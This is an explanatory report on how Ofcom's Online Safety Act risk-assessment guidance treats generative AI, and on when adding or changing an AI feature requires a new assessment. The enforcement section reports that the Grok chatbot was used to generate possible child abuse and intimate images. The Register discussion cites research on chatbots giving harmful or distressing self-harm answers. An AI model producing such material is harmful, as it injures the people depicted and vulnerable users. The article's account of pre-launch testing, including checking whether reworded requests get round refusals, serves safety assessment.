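# Generative AI in Ofcom's Risk Assessment Guidance and Register of Risks

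## How the duty to assess risk works

The *Online Safety Act 2023* is a UK law that makes providers of many online services responsible for protecting users from illegal content, and children from certain content that is legal but harmful to them. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces it. Most of the Act's duties apply to two types of service. A user-to-user service lets users encounter content that other users generated, uploaded or shared. This includes social networks, messaging apps, forums, marketplaces and many games. A search service lets people search more than one website or database. Providers of both must assess and record the risk that their users will encounter illegal content, and then take measures against it.

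The Act has no separate duty to assess generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Sections 9 and 26, which contain the duty for illegal content, refer to algorithms and functionalities in general terms, so providers assess an AI feature under the same duty as a comment box or a livestream. People disagree about whether Ofcom should name generative AI as a risk factor, whether adding an AI feature obliges a provider to assess again, and whether the Act covers the chatbots that cause the most concern.

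### Who writes what

The process starts with Ofcom, which must assess the risks of harm across the whole sector under section 98 of the Act, identify which characteristics of services are relevant to those risks, and publish the findings in a register. These characteristics include functionalities, user base, business model, governance and other systems. Ofcom publishes one Register of Risks for illegal harms and another for harms to children. *Risk Assessment under the UK Online Safety Act* (Fukuoka, 2025), a set of slides from Ofcom's head of risk management standards, calls the Registers the regulator's "repository of evidence".

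Ofcom uses each Register to draw up Risk Profiles, which are short checklists of risk factors. A risk factor is a characteristic of a service, such as direct messaging or child users, that Ofcom links to a higher risk of harm. According to Ofcom's current guidance, *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026), the Profiles include only the characteristics most strongly linked to harm. They omit those for which Ofcom has more limited evidence and those it inferred from the similarity between two harms. A characteristic can therefore appear in the Register but not in the Profile.

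Section 99 of the Act requires Ofcom to produce guidance to help providers with their own assessments, and to revise it when the Profiles or the underlying evidence change. Separately, Ofcom writes Codes of Practice, which list safety measures such as content moderation, reporting tools and governance rules.

The provider's part comes last. For a user-to-user service, section 9 requires an assessment that covers, among other things:

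- the user base, and the different ways people use the service;
- the risk that users encounter each kind of priority illegal content (content linked to the offences listed in the Act), taking each kind separately, and other illegal content;
- the risk that someone uses the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence;
- the functionalities that make either more likely;
- the nature and severity of the harm, and how the design and operation of the service raise or lower the risk.

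Section 26 of the Act gives search services a narrower duty. They must assess the risk that people encounter illegal content in or through search results, considering how the service indexes, organises and presents those results. They do not have to assess whether someone could use the service to commit an offence.

### What binds a provider and what is advice

The Act requires providers to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Ofcom interprets this to mean that the assessment must cover every element in section 9 or 26, be specific to the service and accurately reflect its risks. Providers are also legally required to take account of the Risk Profile, because the Act includes this in its definition of an assessment. They must keep the assessment up to date and carry out a further one before making any significant change to the service's design or operation.

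Ofcom's four-step method is advisory. A provider may use its own method, but it must still reach and justify a separate risk level for each kind of priority illegal content and for any other illegal content it assesses. However, Ofcom warns that a provider that ignores the basic types of evidence may produce an assessment that is not suitable and sufficient, which would breach the duty.

The Codes are also optional, but under section 49 of the Act, a provider that adopts all the recommended measures relevant to its service counts as complying with the related safety duties. A provider may choose other measures, but it must then have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy, and explain to Ofcom how those measures meet the duty. Small firms without a legal department are therefore likely to follow the Codes by default.

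### Dates and versions

The documents have come out in stages. The dates below come from Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance*, except the last, which is the publication date on the guidance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | Ofcom publishes the illegal harms documents, including the first risk assessment guidance and Codes |
| 16 March 2025 | Deadline for the first illegal content risk assessments |
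| 17 March 2025 | The illegal content Codes come into force |
| 24 April 2025 | Ofcom publishes the children's risk assessment guidance and the first children's Codes |
| 24 July 2025 | Deadline for the first children's risk assessments |
| 25 June 2026 | Ofcom publishes version 2.0 of the illegal content guidance and Risk Profiles |

The text described here is version 2.0, which replaced a version dated 7 February 2025. Ofcom still listed version 2.0 as current in *Online safety regulatory documents* in November 2026.

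Ofcom issued the new version because of a legal change that had little to do with AI. In December 2025 the government made two more offences priority offences: encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted image of genitals). In *New priority offences* (2026), Ofcom merged self-harm with the existing kind for suicide and made cyberflashing a separate kind, which raised the number of kinds of priority illegal content from 17 to 18. Providers had to review and update their assessments to match. Ofcom revised the Register at the same time, and the full statement mentions added research on AI chatbots in the chapter on suicide and self-harm.

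Ofcom is changing the Codes more often than the guidance. It replaced the illegal content Code for user-to-user services at the end of September 2026 and again at the start of November.

### Step 1: kinds of content and risk factors

A provider begins with the 18 kinds of illegal content into which Ofcom has grouped more than 130 offences. They include terrorism, hate, fraud, intimate image abuse, foreign interference, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Providers of user-to-user services split the last of these into grooming, images of child sexual abuse, and links to such images. The images are usually called CSAM, for child sexual abuse material, and include computer-generated ones. The provider also considers whether it has reason to expect other kinds of illegal content.

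The provider then works through the Risk Profile, a questionnaire about the type of service (such as a social network, marketplace or file-sharing site), whether children use it, and whether users can post anonymously, livestream, send encrypted messages or forward content. Each "yes" selects a risk factor, and Ofcom lists the kinds of harm it most strongly links to that factor. For example, it links file-sharing services to terrorism, weapons, CSAM images and intimate image abuse. Every user-to-user service also has to consider three general factors: its user base, business model and commercial profile. The questionnaire for search services is much shorter and covers the type of search engine, child users, search suggestions and image search.

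### Step 2: likelihood, impact and a risk level

The provider now judges, for each kind of content, how likely it is to occur and how much harm it would do. For user-to-user services, the number of risk factors from Step 1 is one guide to likelihood, but Ofcom wants providers to consider it as a proportion of the factors its Profile links to that kind of content. The Profile links 17 specific risk factors to terrorism and four to extreme pornography, so having three of them would count as "many" for extreme pornography but few for terrorism.

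The Profile is a starting point. Ofcom also tells providers to look for characteristics of their own service that could raise the risk but that the Profile does not list, and to consider unintended uses as well as intended ones. A feature can therefore belong in an assessment even if Ofcom has never named it, but the provider has to identify it without prompting.

Ofcom divides the evidence for these judgements into two types. Every provider should consider the core evidence: the risk factors from the Profile, user complaints and reports, data about users such as age, analysis of past incidents, the relevant parts of the Register, evidence on how well existing controls work, and any other relevant information the provider already holds. Enhanced evidence, which takes more effort to get, includes product tests, results from content moderation systems, commissioned research, external audits,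 and consultation with experts, users or groups that represent them. Ofcom generally expects it from services with more than 7 million UK users, services with several risk factors for a harm, and any provider whose core evidence leaves the risk unclear.

In one of Ofcom's examples, a provider has several risk factors for a harm but finds almost no sign of it in the core evidence. The provider may not conclude from this alone that the risk is low. Because the complaints data conflicts with the Profile, it should gather enhanced evidence until it can assign a risk level. If the complaints had confirmed the harm, the core evidence would have been enough.

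The risk level is negligible, low, medium or high, and it takes existing controls into account. Ofcom's tables are meant to inform the provider's judgement, and Ofcom warns against applying them mechanically. Broadly, a substantial amount of illegal content on the service points to high risk even with good controls, and a moderate amount points to at least medium. Size matters less, since reach alone is not necessarily a strong indicator, but more than 7 million monthly UK users makes high impact more likely, and between 700,000 and 7 million makes medium impact more likely. Severe harm to a few people can justify a high rating on its own. Where the evidence is inconclusive, Ofcom expects the provider to choose the higher level.

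The worked examples are surprisingly strict. In one, a hypothetical video platform with about 10 million monthly UK users has cut hateful content to 0.01% of views by investing heavily in moderation. Ofcom still rates it high risk for hate, because even that share of views reaches a significant number of people. Ofcom rates a ticketing site with 200,000 users, where a small number of buyers each month fall for fake tickets, as medium risk for fraud. It rates a game with 15,000 users and a chat function, but no history of fraud complaints, as low risk.

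Ofcom provides separate tables for CSAM and grooming, in which a service's design can determine its risk rating even if no harm has been found. For example, Ofcom would normally expect a high rating for CSAM images from any file-sharing or pornography service on which users can generate, upload or share images. A service can rate this risk "negligible" only if its functions do not let users generate, upload or share images or videos.

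### Step 3: measures and records

The risk level then determines much of what the provider has to do. Some measures in the Codes apply to every service, some only to services at medium or high risk of one particular harm, and some only to services at medium or high risk of two or more. A service's size and functionalities also affect which measures apply. The added costs therefore begin at medium risk, which gives a provider a financial reason to end up with a low rating. Two things counter this incentive. Ofcom prefers the higher level in doubtful cases, and providers must record the evidence and reasoning behind each rating.

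The assessment has legal weight beyond the Codes. Under section 10 of the Act, a user-to-user provider must mitigate the risks of harm "as identified in the most recent illegal content risk assessment", and the findings help to determine which measures are proportionate. This part of the duty therefore does not clearly cover risks that the provider overlooks. The provider must still take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content, and an assessment that misses an obvious risk may fail the "suitable and sufficient" standard. But the gap explains why so much argument is about what the checklists prompt providers to look for.

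The record must show how the provider carried out the assessment and what it found. Ofcom's list of what to record includes the risk factors identified, any additional characteristics considered, the risk level for each kind of content with reasons, the person responsible, and the Codes measures the provider has adopted or decided against. A provider that has used alternative measures must explain how they meet the duty.

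### Step 4: report, review and enforcement

Finally, the provider reports the results to its senior management, monitors whether its measures work, and reviews the assessment. The Act requires the provider to take "appropriate steps" to keep the assessment up to date, while Ofcom recommends reviewing it at least every 12 months. The provider must also update it if Ofcom makes a significant change to a relevant Risk Profile.

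Most assessments stay private. But providers of Category 1 and Category 2A services, the classes of user-to-user and search service with extra duties, must send Ofcom their records and publish a summary of the findings. Ofcom published the register of these services on 10 July 2026. It can also ask other providers for their records. *Ofcom's approach to implementing the Online Safety Act* (2023, last revised July 2026) reports that Ofcom received 104 such records in 2025. Ofcom ran a further round of requests from May to July 2026.

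Under Schedule 13 to the Act, a provider that fails to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment faces a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom counts global revenue from the relevant parts of the provider's regulated services, according to *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025), a news item from the Society for Computers and Law. The penalty must be proportionate to the failure. Ofcom can also require the provider to remedy the failure.

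### The children's assessment

Providers of services that children are likely to use must do a second assessment and record it separately. Ofcom's *Children's Risk Assessment Guidance and Children's Risk Profiles* (2025) sets out the same four steps, two types of evidence and maximum penalty. The assessment covers different content, most of which is legal for adults. It includes four kinds of "primary priority" content (pornography, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders) and eight kinds of "priority" content, among them bullying, depictions of serious violence and dangerous stunts. The provider must also consider other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom has identified two kinds so far: content that stigmatises body types, and content that promotes depression and despair.

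The provider must consider children in different age groups separately. It must also look at features that the illegal content assessment treats less directly, such as those that affect how much time children spend on the service or that let adults find and contact them. The children's assessment has its own Risk Profiles, so a provider whose service has an AI feature and young users must consult both sets.

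## Whether generative AI is a named risk factor

Ofcom discusses generative AI in the Register of Risks but does not list it as a risk factor in either Risk Profile for illegal content. Several organisations asked for it to be added in 2026, but Ofcom decided against this "at this stage" in *Illegal Harms updates* (2026), the statement published with the current guidance. This matters because providers are legally required to take account of Ofcom's findings in the Risk Profiles but not those in the Register.

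### What Ofcom wrote in the Register

In the introduction to the December 2024 Register, Ofcom uses generative AI to illustrate how quickly online risks change. Ofcom says people can use image-generation models to create CSAM, and that studies have pointed to the use of deepfakes (synthetic or altered recordings and images of real people) in foreign interference campaigns. Other users have obtained instructions for acquiring unlicensed firearms, or produced convincing audio and text messages to deceive fraud victims. Ofcom also includes terrorism among these examples in its summary of findings.

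Ofcom added some of this evidence after consulting on a draft in November 2023. It explains in an annex to the final documents that it added more on generative AI because researchers had published more in the meantime and various respondents wanted it to acknowledge the technology's role. For the terrorism chapter, Ofcom used evidence from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks how terrorists use the internet.

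The introduction establishes that people misuse generative AI, but not how often. Ofcom's summary gives figures for other harms. For example, 87% of adult internet users said they had come across a scam or fraud online, and a quarter of those had lost money. The summary gives no comparable figure for generative AI.

Risk factors describe the service under assessment, but most of Ofcom's examples could involve content made with AI tools outside that service. For instance, a fraudster can clone a voice with software on a laptop and send the recording through a messaging app that has no AI features. These examples therefore do not show that adding an AI tool makes a service riskier.

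In the same summary, Ofcom identifies four functionalities as particularly risky: end-to-end encryption, anonymity, livestreaming and content recommender systems. All four are in the user-to-user Risk Profile. Ofcom mentions generative AI in the next paragraph, but there it recommends regular risk assessments and clear accountability within the company so that providers notice new risks themselves.

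In June 2026, Ofcom added research to the suicide and self-harm chapter on the risk that chatbots produce harmful material about suicide or self-harm, and that their answers distress people looking for informal mental health support. Samaritans, a crisis helpline charity, welcomed the addition, as did the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, a research programme. Ofcom checks evidence for the Register against standards for method, ethics, reliability and independence, so it presumably considered the chatbot research sound.

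The other AI passages seem unchanged. Ofcom's *Table showing updates to Illegal Harms regulatory documents and guidance* lists new evidence only on self-harm and cyberflashing. On its page for the statement, Ofcom mentions one further edit, a clarification in the chapter on sexual exploitation of adults. The passages on AI in connection with CSAM, fraud, foreign interference, terrorism and firearms therefore appear to date from around the end of 2024.

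### What the Risk Profiles cover

The Profile questionnaire has 23 questions for user-to-user services and five for search services. In version 2.0 of the guidance, none of these questions is about whether the service has a chatbot or an image generator, or whether users post AI-generated content. Recommender systems, an older type of AI, are a risk factor for user-to-user services. Ofcom defines them as using a machine learning model to rank suggestions.

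Deepfakes come up in three places, each time under a different factor:

- **Posting images or videos (user-to-user services).** Ofcom tells providers to consider edited images, and gives the example of deepfakes that depict performers in legal pornography as children.
- **General search.** Ofcom warns that search engines give relatively easy access to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, particularly deepfake pornography.
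- **Image search.** Ofcom mentions concerns that people use reverse image search to find intimate images of a particular person, including deepfakes.

The table below compares the AI risks that Ofcom describes in the Register with the user-to-user Profile. The third column gives the number of specific risk factors that Ofcom links to each harm. The last column shows whether these include posting images or videos, which is the only factor in that Profile where Ofcom mentions deepfakes.

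| Harm | Role of generative AI, according to the Register | Linked risk factors | Posting images or videos included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM images | Image-generation models can create them | 13 | Yes |
| Terrorism | Can help to create terrorism content | 17 | Yes |
| Foreign interference | Deepfakes support campaigns | 13 | Yes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Chatbots may give harmful or distressing answers | 13 | Yes |
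| Fraud | Convincing audio or text deceives victims | 14 | No |
| Firearms and other weapons | Can provide instructions for obtaining firearms | 8 | No |

The most surprising gap is that the risk factors Ofcom links to fraud don't mention deepfake videos of celebrities promoting fake investments. The closest factor is fake user profiles, where Ofcom discusses impersonation and fake images but not AI.

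Ofcom links suicide and self-harm to 13 risk factors, including discussion forums, group messaging, comments, livestreaming and hyperlinks. Apart from recommender systems, nearly all of them involve people communicating with each other or sharing material. None describes a person talking alone to a chatbot, which is the situation in the research that Ofcom has just added to the Register.

### The dispute over naming it

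Ofcom received 16 responses to its March 2026 consultation on the new priority offences and names seven organisations that commented on generative AI. The End Violence Against Women Coalition and the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, asked Ofcom to add it to the Risk Profiles. The Coalition and Internet Matters, which advises families on online safety, asked Ofcom to make AI risks an urgent priority. The Centre for Protecting Women Online said generative AI was increasing harm to women and girls. Samaritans and the Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, asked when Ofcom would update its documents, how it would collect the evidence and why it had not done so already.

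Ofcom reports no response that opposed naming generative AI, but some companies wanted a simpler system. The Middle Tech Coalition, an industry group, suggested merging more of the overlapping harms. It also argued that adding the word "self-harm" to the search Profile was not a significant change for low-risk services without the relevant functions. Ofcom disagreed. If adding one harm helps to make a change significant, as Ofcom holds, adding an AI factor almost certainly would too. Every provider to which the factor applied would then have to update its assessment.

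The main reason Ofcom gave for refusing was that naming generative AI properly would mean reviewing many kinds of illegal harm, which would have delayed protections against the two new offences the consultation covered. That was a reasonable way to order the work, because the government had already changed the law and Ofcom must consult on updates when that happens. But the argument concerns Ofcom's workload rather than how risky generative AI is, and it became much weaker once the update was out. The Act requires Ofcom to keep the Register and the Profiles up to date, and Ofcom has given no date for the wider review.

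Ofcom's second reason was that it was still building its evidence base on how people use AI and what risks result. Ofcom reserves the Profiles for the characteristics most strongly linked to harm. In June 2026 it said that more work was needed to properly answer whether generative AI meets this test, but it did not say that generative AI had failed it.

In the same update, Ofcom added research on "Com groups" to the suicide and self-harm chapter. These are online networks whose members commit serious offences and sometimes coerce victims into harming themselves. The research described how they use direct and group messages to groom and manipulate people, and because of this Ofcom made both types of messaging risk factors for suicide and self-harm. Ofcom also added the chatbot research to this chapter, but did not add a new risk factor in response to it.

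There are reasons to treat direct messaging and generative AI differently. Direct messaging was already in the Profile, so Ofcom only had to link it to another harm. It is also easy to define, and a provider knows whether its service has it. "Generative AI" could refer to a companion chatbot, a photo-editing tool or a written summary above search results, and these carry different risks. If the factor also covered AI-generated posts from users, almost every social network would have to tick the box, and providers would learn very little from doing so.

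In the 2024 annex, Ofcom's definition of content recommender systems excludes those that recommend only goods and services for sale. Ofcom lacked evidence that these systems spread illegal content, and it thought that a distinct technology would need its own policy. The same reasoning would favour several narrow AI risk factors over one broad one. For example, a factor for tools that generate realistic images of people would be much easier to test against evidence on intimate image abuse than a factor for AI in general.

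Ofcom has sometimes included a factor in the Profile despite limited research. It acknowledges that there is little research on cyberflashing, yet it links seven risk factors to the offence, including direct messaging and posting images. That link is nearly self-evident, though, because the offence consists of sending an image. For generative AI, by contrast, somebody has to show that a feature makes illegal content more likely on the service that offers it. Providers are well placed to collect such data. The Centre for Protecting Women Online asked Ofcom to require better data from them, including on AI-generated content. Ofcom replied that providers must list the evidence they use, but that its guidance does not prescribe its form.

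Ofcom could also argue that the existing factors already capture the risk. It made this argument about dating services, which the End Violence Against Women Coalition wanted listed as a risk factor for cyberflashing. Ofcom answered that dating services typically have user profiles, user connections and direct messaging, all of which are already listed. The argument works fairly well for deepfake pornography, since someone has to post the image before other users can see it, but badly for chatbots, where the service's own software can produce the harmful material.

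Finally, Ofcom pointed out that its Codes already apply to AI-generated content that users share on user-to-user services, and to generative AI services within the scope of the Act. But a provider that overlooks its AI feature may rate the risk too low and conclude that many of the Codes' measures do not apply to it. The Codes therefore depend on the risk assessment, which is the subject of the critics' complaint.

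### What naming it would change

Naming generative AI as a risk factor would most directly affect how providers assess the likelihood of a harm. Providers of user-to-user services judge likelihood partly by the share of the risk factors linked to that harm that their service has, and a feature Ofcom has not listed does not count towards that share.

Suppose a hobby forum has anonymous accounts, a search function for users' posts and an AI assistant. Anonymity and search are two of the eight factors linked to firearms and other weapons. If Ofcom made AI assistants a ninth, the forum's share of the factors would rise from a quarter to a third. One extra factor would make less difference for terrorism, which has a much longer list. Ofcom sets no number at which "few" factors become "several", and it tells providers to consider the factors' combined effect as well as the total, so one more factor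 would rarely decide a rating by itself.

Naming generative AI as a risk factor could affect how much work a provider does. The additional factor could bring the provider into the group that Ofcom expects to gather enhanced evidence. The AI feature would also appear in the provider's record even if nobody had complained about it. A provider that later added such a feature would be changing its risk factors, which Ofcom treats as a strong sign that a new assessment is due.

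Providers are also expected to look for risks that the Profile omits, so they cannot ignore generative AI just because it is not listed. In a note to the Profile, Ofcom explains that a harm may be missing from a factor's entry because the evidence is weaker or because Ofcom has none yet, so an omission does not mean that Ofcom has found something safe. A careful provider should examine its AI feature whether or not generative AI is named. Naming it would make the most difference to providers that only complete the questionnaire, which are probably also the most likely to miss the risk.

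Providers of search services judge likelihood from their own evidence and the Register's chapter on search, not by counting risk factors. For a search engine that adds AI-written answers, new evidence in that chapter would therefore matter more than a new entry in the Profile. Ofcom does not list that chapter among those changed in June 2026.

### The children's documents

The June 2026 decision on generative AI concerned only the illegal harms documents, not Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025). Ofcom's list of regulatory documents, which includes changes up to mid-November 2026, shows no superseded edition of the children's Register, so the April 2025 text appears to be current. That text does not include the chatbot research that Ofcom added to the illegal harms Register a year later.

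That research may be at least as relevant to children. To treat a post as illegal self-harm content, a provider needs reasonable grounds to infer that whoever posted it intended to encourage or assist serious self-harm, and intent is hard to identify in a chatbot's answer. The children's duties also cover legal self-harm content. Ofcom notes that some of the evidence and risk factors for self-harm are the same in both Registers. A provider with young users and a chatbot therefore has good reason to read the updated suicide and self-harm chapter for its children's assessment too.

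## What a provider must do when it adds an AI feature

The rule on significant changes will usually require a provider to assess a generative AI feature before launching it, even though the Risk Profiles do not name generative AI. A significant change is one of three triggers for revisiting a risk assessment.

### When a provider must reassess

The three triggers are a routine review, a significant change that Ofcom makes to a relevant Risk Profile, and a significant change to the service.

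The provider should have a written policy that sets the timetable for routine reviews and names a person responsible for them. Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months. If little has changed, a limited review may be enough. But Ofcom warns that new technology and trends in user behaviour can make an assessment out of date even if the service stays the same. An image-sharing site with no AI tools may therefore need a review if its users have started to upload AI-generated pictures.

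When Ofcom changes a Risk Profile, the provider checks whether any new risk factors, or new links between factors and harms, apply to its service. The June 2026 changes triggered this check but gave providers no reason to review an AI feature.

The rule on significant changes matters most for AI because it applies before users get the feature. The new assessment must cover the impacts of the proposed change. This can mean reassessing the whole service, since a new tool may make an existing function, such as direct messaging, more dangerous.

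If a change brings a service within the Act for the first time, the provider has three months after the change to complete its first risk assessment. A photo-editing app could therefore open a public gallery for its users' pictures and assess the risks afterwards, but a social network already covered by the Act would have to assess the same editing tool before adding it.

Section 11 of the Act applies the same rule to the children's assessment, so a provider with young users has to consider an AI feature twice. Ofcom lets providers carry out the two assessments together, but each may require different safety measures. For a photo-editing tool, the illegal content assessment would cover intimate images made without consent, and the children's assessment would cover legal pornography that the tool might produce where children can see it.

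### What counts as a significant change

Ofcom defines a significant change as one that is "reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users". Very minor or routine changes do not count. Size matters here: a relatively minor change to a large service is likely to be significant, while a small service could make a much larger one without needing a new assessment. Ofcom considers a change very likely to be significant if it does any of the following:

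- alters the risk factors identified in the last assessment;
- materially affects a substantial proportion of users, or changes the kind of users the provider expects;
- materially affects a vulnerable group, such as children;
- materially affects how well existing safety measures work;
- materially affects the revenue model, growth strategy or ownership in a way that influences the design of the service.

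Ofcom offers questions to help providers apply these tests, such as whether the change introduces new functionalities, makes it easier or more tempting to commit offences, affects how users report content, or involves a different approach to moderation.

Ofcom's examples are most detailed for recommender systems. They include introducing a new recommender, putting a new machine learning model into an existing one, and changing its goal, for instance to maximise viewing time. Other examples are adding or removing direct messaging, encryption or livestreaming, allowing adult content, moving the reporting button, integrating a product from an acquired company, and changing the number of employees. None of the examples involves generative AI, though Ofcom has always presented the list as incomplete. It gave the same examples in the first version of the guidance in December 2024.

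Some of the tests also cover AI that users never see. For example, a provider that replaces human moderators with a language model changes its moderation process and probably its staffing, and Ofcom mentions both kinds of change.

### An invented example: a photo-editing tool

Suppose a social network has 8 million monthly UK users, some of them children. Users need an account. They can post and repost pictures, form groups, and send direct and group messages, but the network has no livestreaming or encrypted messaging. It plans to add an AI tool that edits any photo on request and posts the result. The tests applied to this example below are Ofcom's.

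**Is the change significant?** The change probably meets three of Ofcom's five tests, and one would be enough. The tool is a new functionality for a large user base that includes children, and it makes abusive images easier to create. It may also weaken the network's defences, because hash matching, which compares images with a database of known abuse material, cannot recognise a picture the tool has just made. The network's risk factors stay the same, because users can already post images and there is no factor for AI editing. Checking only the risk factors would therefore miss the change.

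The network has more than 7 million UK users, so it should generally gather more than the core evidence. Ofcom considers product testing particularly appropriate for new features that providers have not widely deployed before. This includes testing technical and design choices before the product is finished, and running trials of how people use it. The network could check whether the tool will undress a photo of a clothed adult volunteer, whether rewording the request gets round a refusal, and how often its moderation system detects the results. Ofcom does not specify how many attempts to make or what failure rate is acceptable.

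In Ofcom's risk table for CSAM images, a service's rating depends partly on whether it lets images be "generated, uploaded or shared" and how many of nine listed risk factors it has. A service with "several" factors is normally at least medium risk, and one with "a lot" is normally high risk. The network has four: it is a social media service, it has child users, and it offers both direct and group messaging. Ofcom doesn't set a number for either term, but the network is probably at least medium risk.

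However, the network had the same four factors before it added the tool. Only other evidence, such as the test results, could show that the risk has risen. The tool would also make a low rating harder to justify. One way to justify one is to have comprehensive systems that make CSAM images very unlikely. Ofcom generally expects such systems to review all images generated on the service, so the network would have to check what the tool produces as well as what users upload.

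The word "generated" matters more for a text-only forum. Its provider can rate the risk as negligible, but not once it adds an image generator. Ofcom already used this wording in December 2024, so later scandals about AI images did not prompt it. The wording probably comes from the Act's definition of user-generated content, which includes content that users generate directly on a service.

For intimate image abuse, the network uses Ofcom's general risk table. The Profile links nine risk factors to this harm, and the network has six of them: social media, user groups, group messaging, direct messaging, posting images and reposting. That is a large share, and Ofcom associates having many risk factors with high risk if there are no effective controls. The potential impact is also high, because the harm can be severe and disproportionately affects women and girls.

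The tool does not change the number of risk factors. The Profile's closest reference to such a tool is under posting images, where Ofcom notes that people may edit images "using functionalities on U2U [user-to-user] services". The network should therefore list the tool as an additional characteristic and start from a high risk rating. To justify a medium rating, it would need good evidence that its controls work. It must also consider images people make with the tool and share elsewhere, because the assessment covers use of the service to facilitate an offence.

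The guidance has a gap here. Ofcom wants ratings to reflect the risk on the service at the time of the assessment, but before launch neither the tool nor its controls are in use. The sensible approach is to rate the service as it would be with the tool and credit only controls that the network has tested.

Besides the usual contents, the network's record should cover the tool, the test results, and the controls and their effect on each rating. After launch, the network should add user complaints about the tool to the evidence for its next review.

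### A harder case: replacing the model

Now suppose the network has already assessed its AI assistant and wants to replace the underlying model. Users would see the same button and could make the same requests. The table applies Ofcom's five tests to both changes.

| Does the change affect... | New photo-editing tool | New model behind the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| the risk factors already identified? | No | No |
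| a substantial proportion of users? | Probably, if everyone can use it | Only if the answers differ materially |
| a vulnerable group? | Yes, children can use it and appear in the photos | Only if the answers children receive differ materially |
| how well safety measures work? | Probably, because hash matching misses new images | Possibly, because filters designed around the old model may work less well |
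| the business model or ownership? | Only if, for example, the network charges for it | Unlikely |

The best reason to treat replacing an assistant's language model as a significant change is Ofcom's example of a new machine learning model in a recommender system. Ofcom explains that the new model's predictions would change the types of content recommended to users, and a new language model could similarly change what an assistant writes. But Ofcom exempts routine changes, and a provider that updates its model every few weeks could reasonably object to a new risk assessment each time.

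In another of Ofcom's examples, a change to a recommender is likely to be significant if testing indicates that it may have a significant impact on the risk from illegal content. As a similar compromise for an assistant, a provider could give the old and new models the same set of harmful requests, and reassess if the new one complies more often or fails in new ways. Ofcom has not said in the guidance whether it would accept this.

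How the duty applies is even less clear when the provider rents the model from another company and that supplier updates it. The duty applies before "making" a significant change, and the provider has arguably not made one. It would still have to keep its assessment up to date, but it might learn of the update only after it has affected users. A contract requiring the supplier to give notice would reduce this problem.

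Ofcom warns that a provider may be making a significant change if it stops using an existing safety measure. Relaxing the restrictions on an existing model, for example by switching off a filter that blocks sexual edits, could therefore require a new assessment even if the provider adds nothing.

### How Ofcom has enforced the duty

The most important AI case so far concerns Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting UK users. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), this followed widespread reports that people were using Grok to generate and share possible CSAM and intimate images, as well as pornography that children could access.

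Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* and Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* both list the duty to carry out an updated risk assessment before any significant change among the obligations at issue in Ofcom's investigation of X. The case page refers more generally to the duty to carry out a suitable and sufficient assessment under section 9, and does not identify a particular change to Grok.

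Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X on 14 October 2026. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could still see age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the children's duties for now without making any findings on them. The investigation into illegal content continues, and section 9 is not among the duties Ofcom dropped. As of that date, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which lets a company respond before a final decision. It planned another update later in the year.

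The case could produce the first ruling on whether a change to an AI feature required a new assessment. But Ofcom could instead decide it on other grounds, such as whether X took proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the images.

A case that does not involve AI may settle more about the timing of risk assessments. Ofcom is investigating whether Meta adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a feature for disappearing content, before launching it in May 2026 (Fox, 2026, *Ofcom opens first investigation into Meta under Online Safety Act*). The investigation, which opened on 6 October, also covers the children's risk assessment (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*). Unlike the model behind a chatbot, Instants is a distinct feature with a clear launch date.

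Meta says that Instants blocks screenshots, reshares and forwarding, and that the company briefed Ofcom before the launch, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*. Those safeguards could support a lower risk rating, but neither the safeguards nor a briefing can replace the assessment. In its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), Ofcom had already told platforms to notify it that they had assessed the risk of significant updates before deploying them.

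A provider must complete its assessment on time and must not rate its risks too low. Ofcom (2026) reported in January that it received 104 assessments in 2025 and had raised serious concerns with 11 platforms. All 11 sent revised versions or more information. Snapchat's first revision still did not accurately reflect how likely illegal content was, so Ofcom threatened enforcement action. Snapchat then reassessed every harm and materially changed its ratings "across the board", which obliged it to adopt a broad range of safety measures.

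Snapchat's case shows that a large company can underestimate its risks even for harms that Ofcom describes in detail. A provider could make the same mistake more easily with a new AI tool, because it has no complaints or moderation data for the tool before launch. In its June *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026), Ofcom reported fining the forum 4chan a total of £540,000, partly for failing to carry out an adequate risk assessment.

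Critics have argued that later safety changes can reveal a poor risk assessment. In a letter asking Ofcom to investigate Meta, the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) wrote that a suitable and sufficient assessment should have captured risks that the platform was "now rushing to close". Such changes are a fair reason to ask to see the assessment, but they do not prove that it was inadequate, because the company may be responding to new evidence. For an AI feature, pre-launch test results would help to show which explanation is right.

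### Are the general tests enough?

The argument for leaving the guidance unchanged is that the duty is already broad. It applies to any aspect of a service's design or operation, and Ofcom explicitly mentions new functionalities. The photo-editing tool in the example meets several of the tests without any mention of AI. General wording also lasts longer. A list of AI features written in December 2024 would probably have needed revising by now, and some providers might have treated any feature missing from it as exempt.

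But for recommender systems, Ofcom gives four examples instead of relying on general wording, and one covers a change of model that users might never notice. Providers of AI assistants have to reason by analogy, and those that want to launch quickly have an incentive to decide that the analogy does not hold. In *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the law firm CMS already advises all businesses covered by the Act to make sure their assessments address generative content, AI technologies and chatbots.

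Adding examples would also be easier than adding a risk factor, because an example would only clarify an existing duty. Ofcom would only need to show that certain changes are reasonably likely to have a significant impact on risk.

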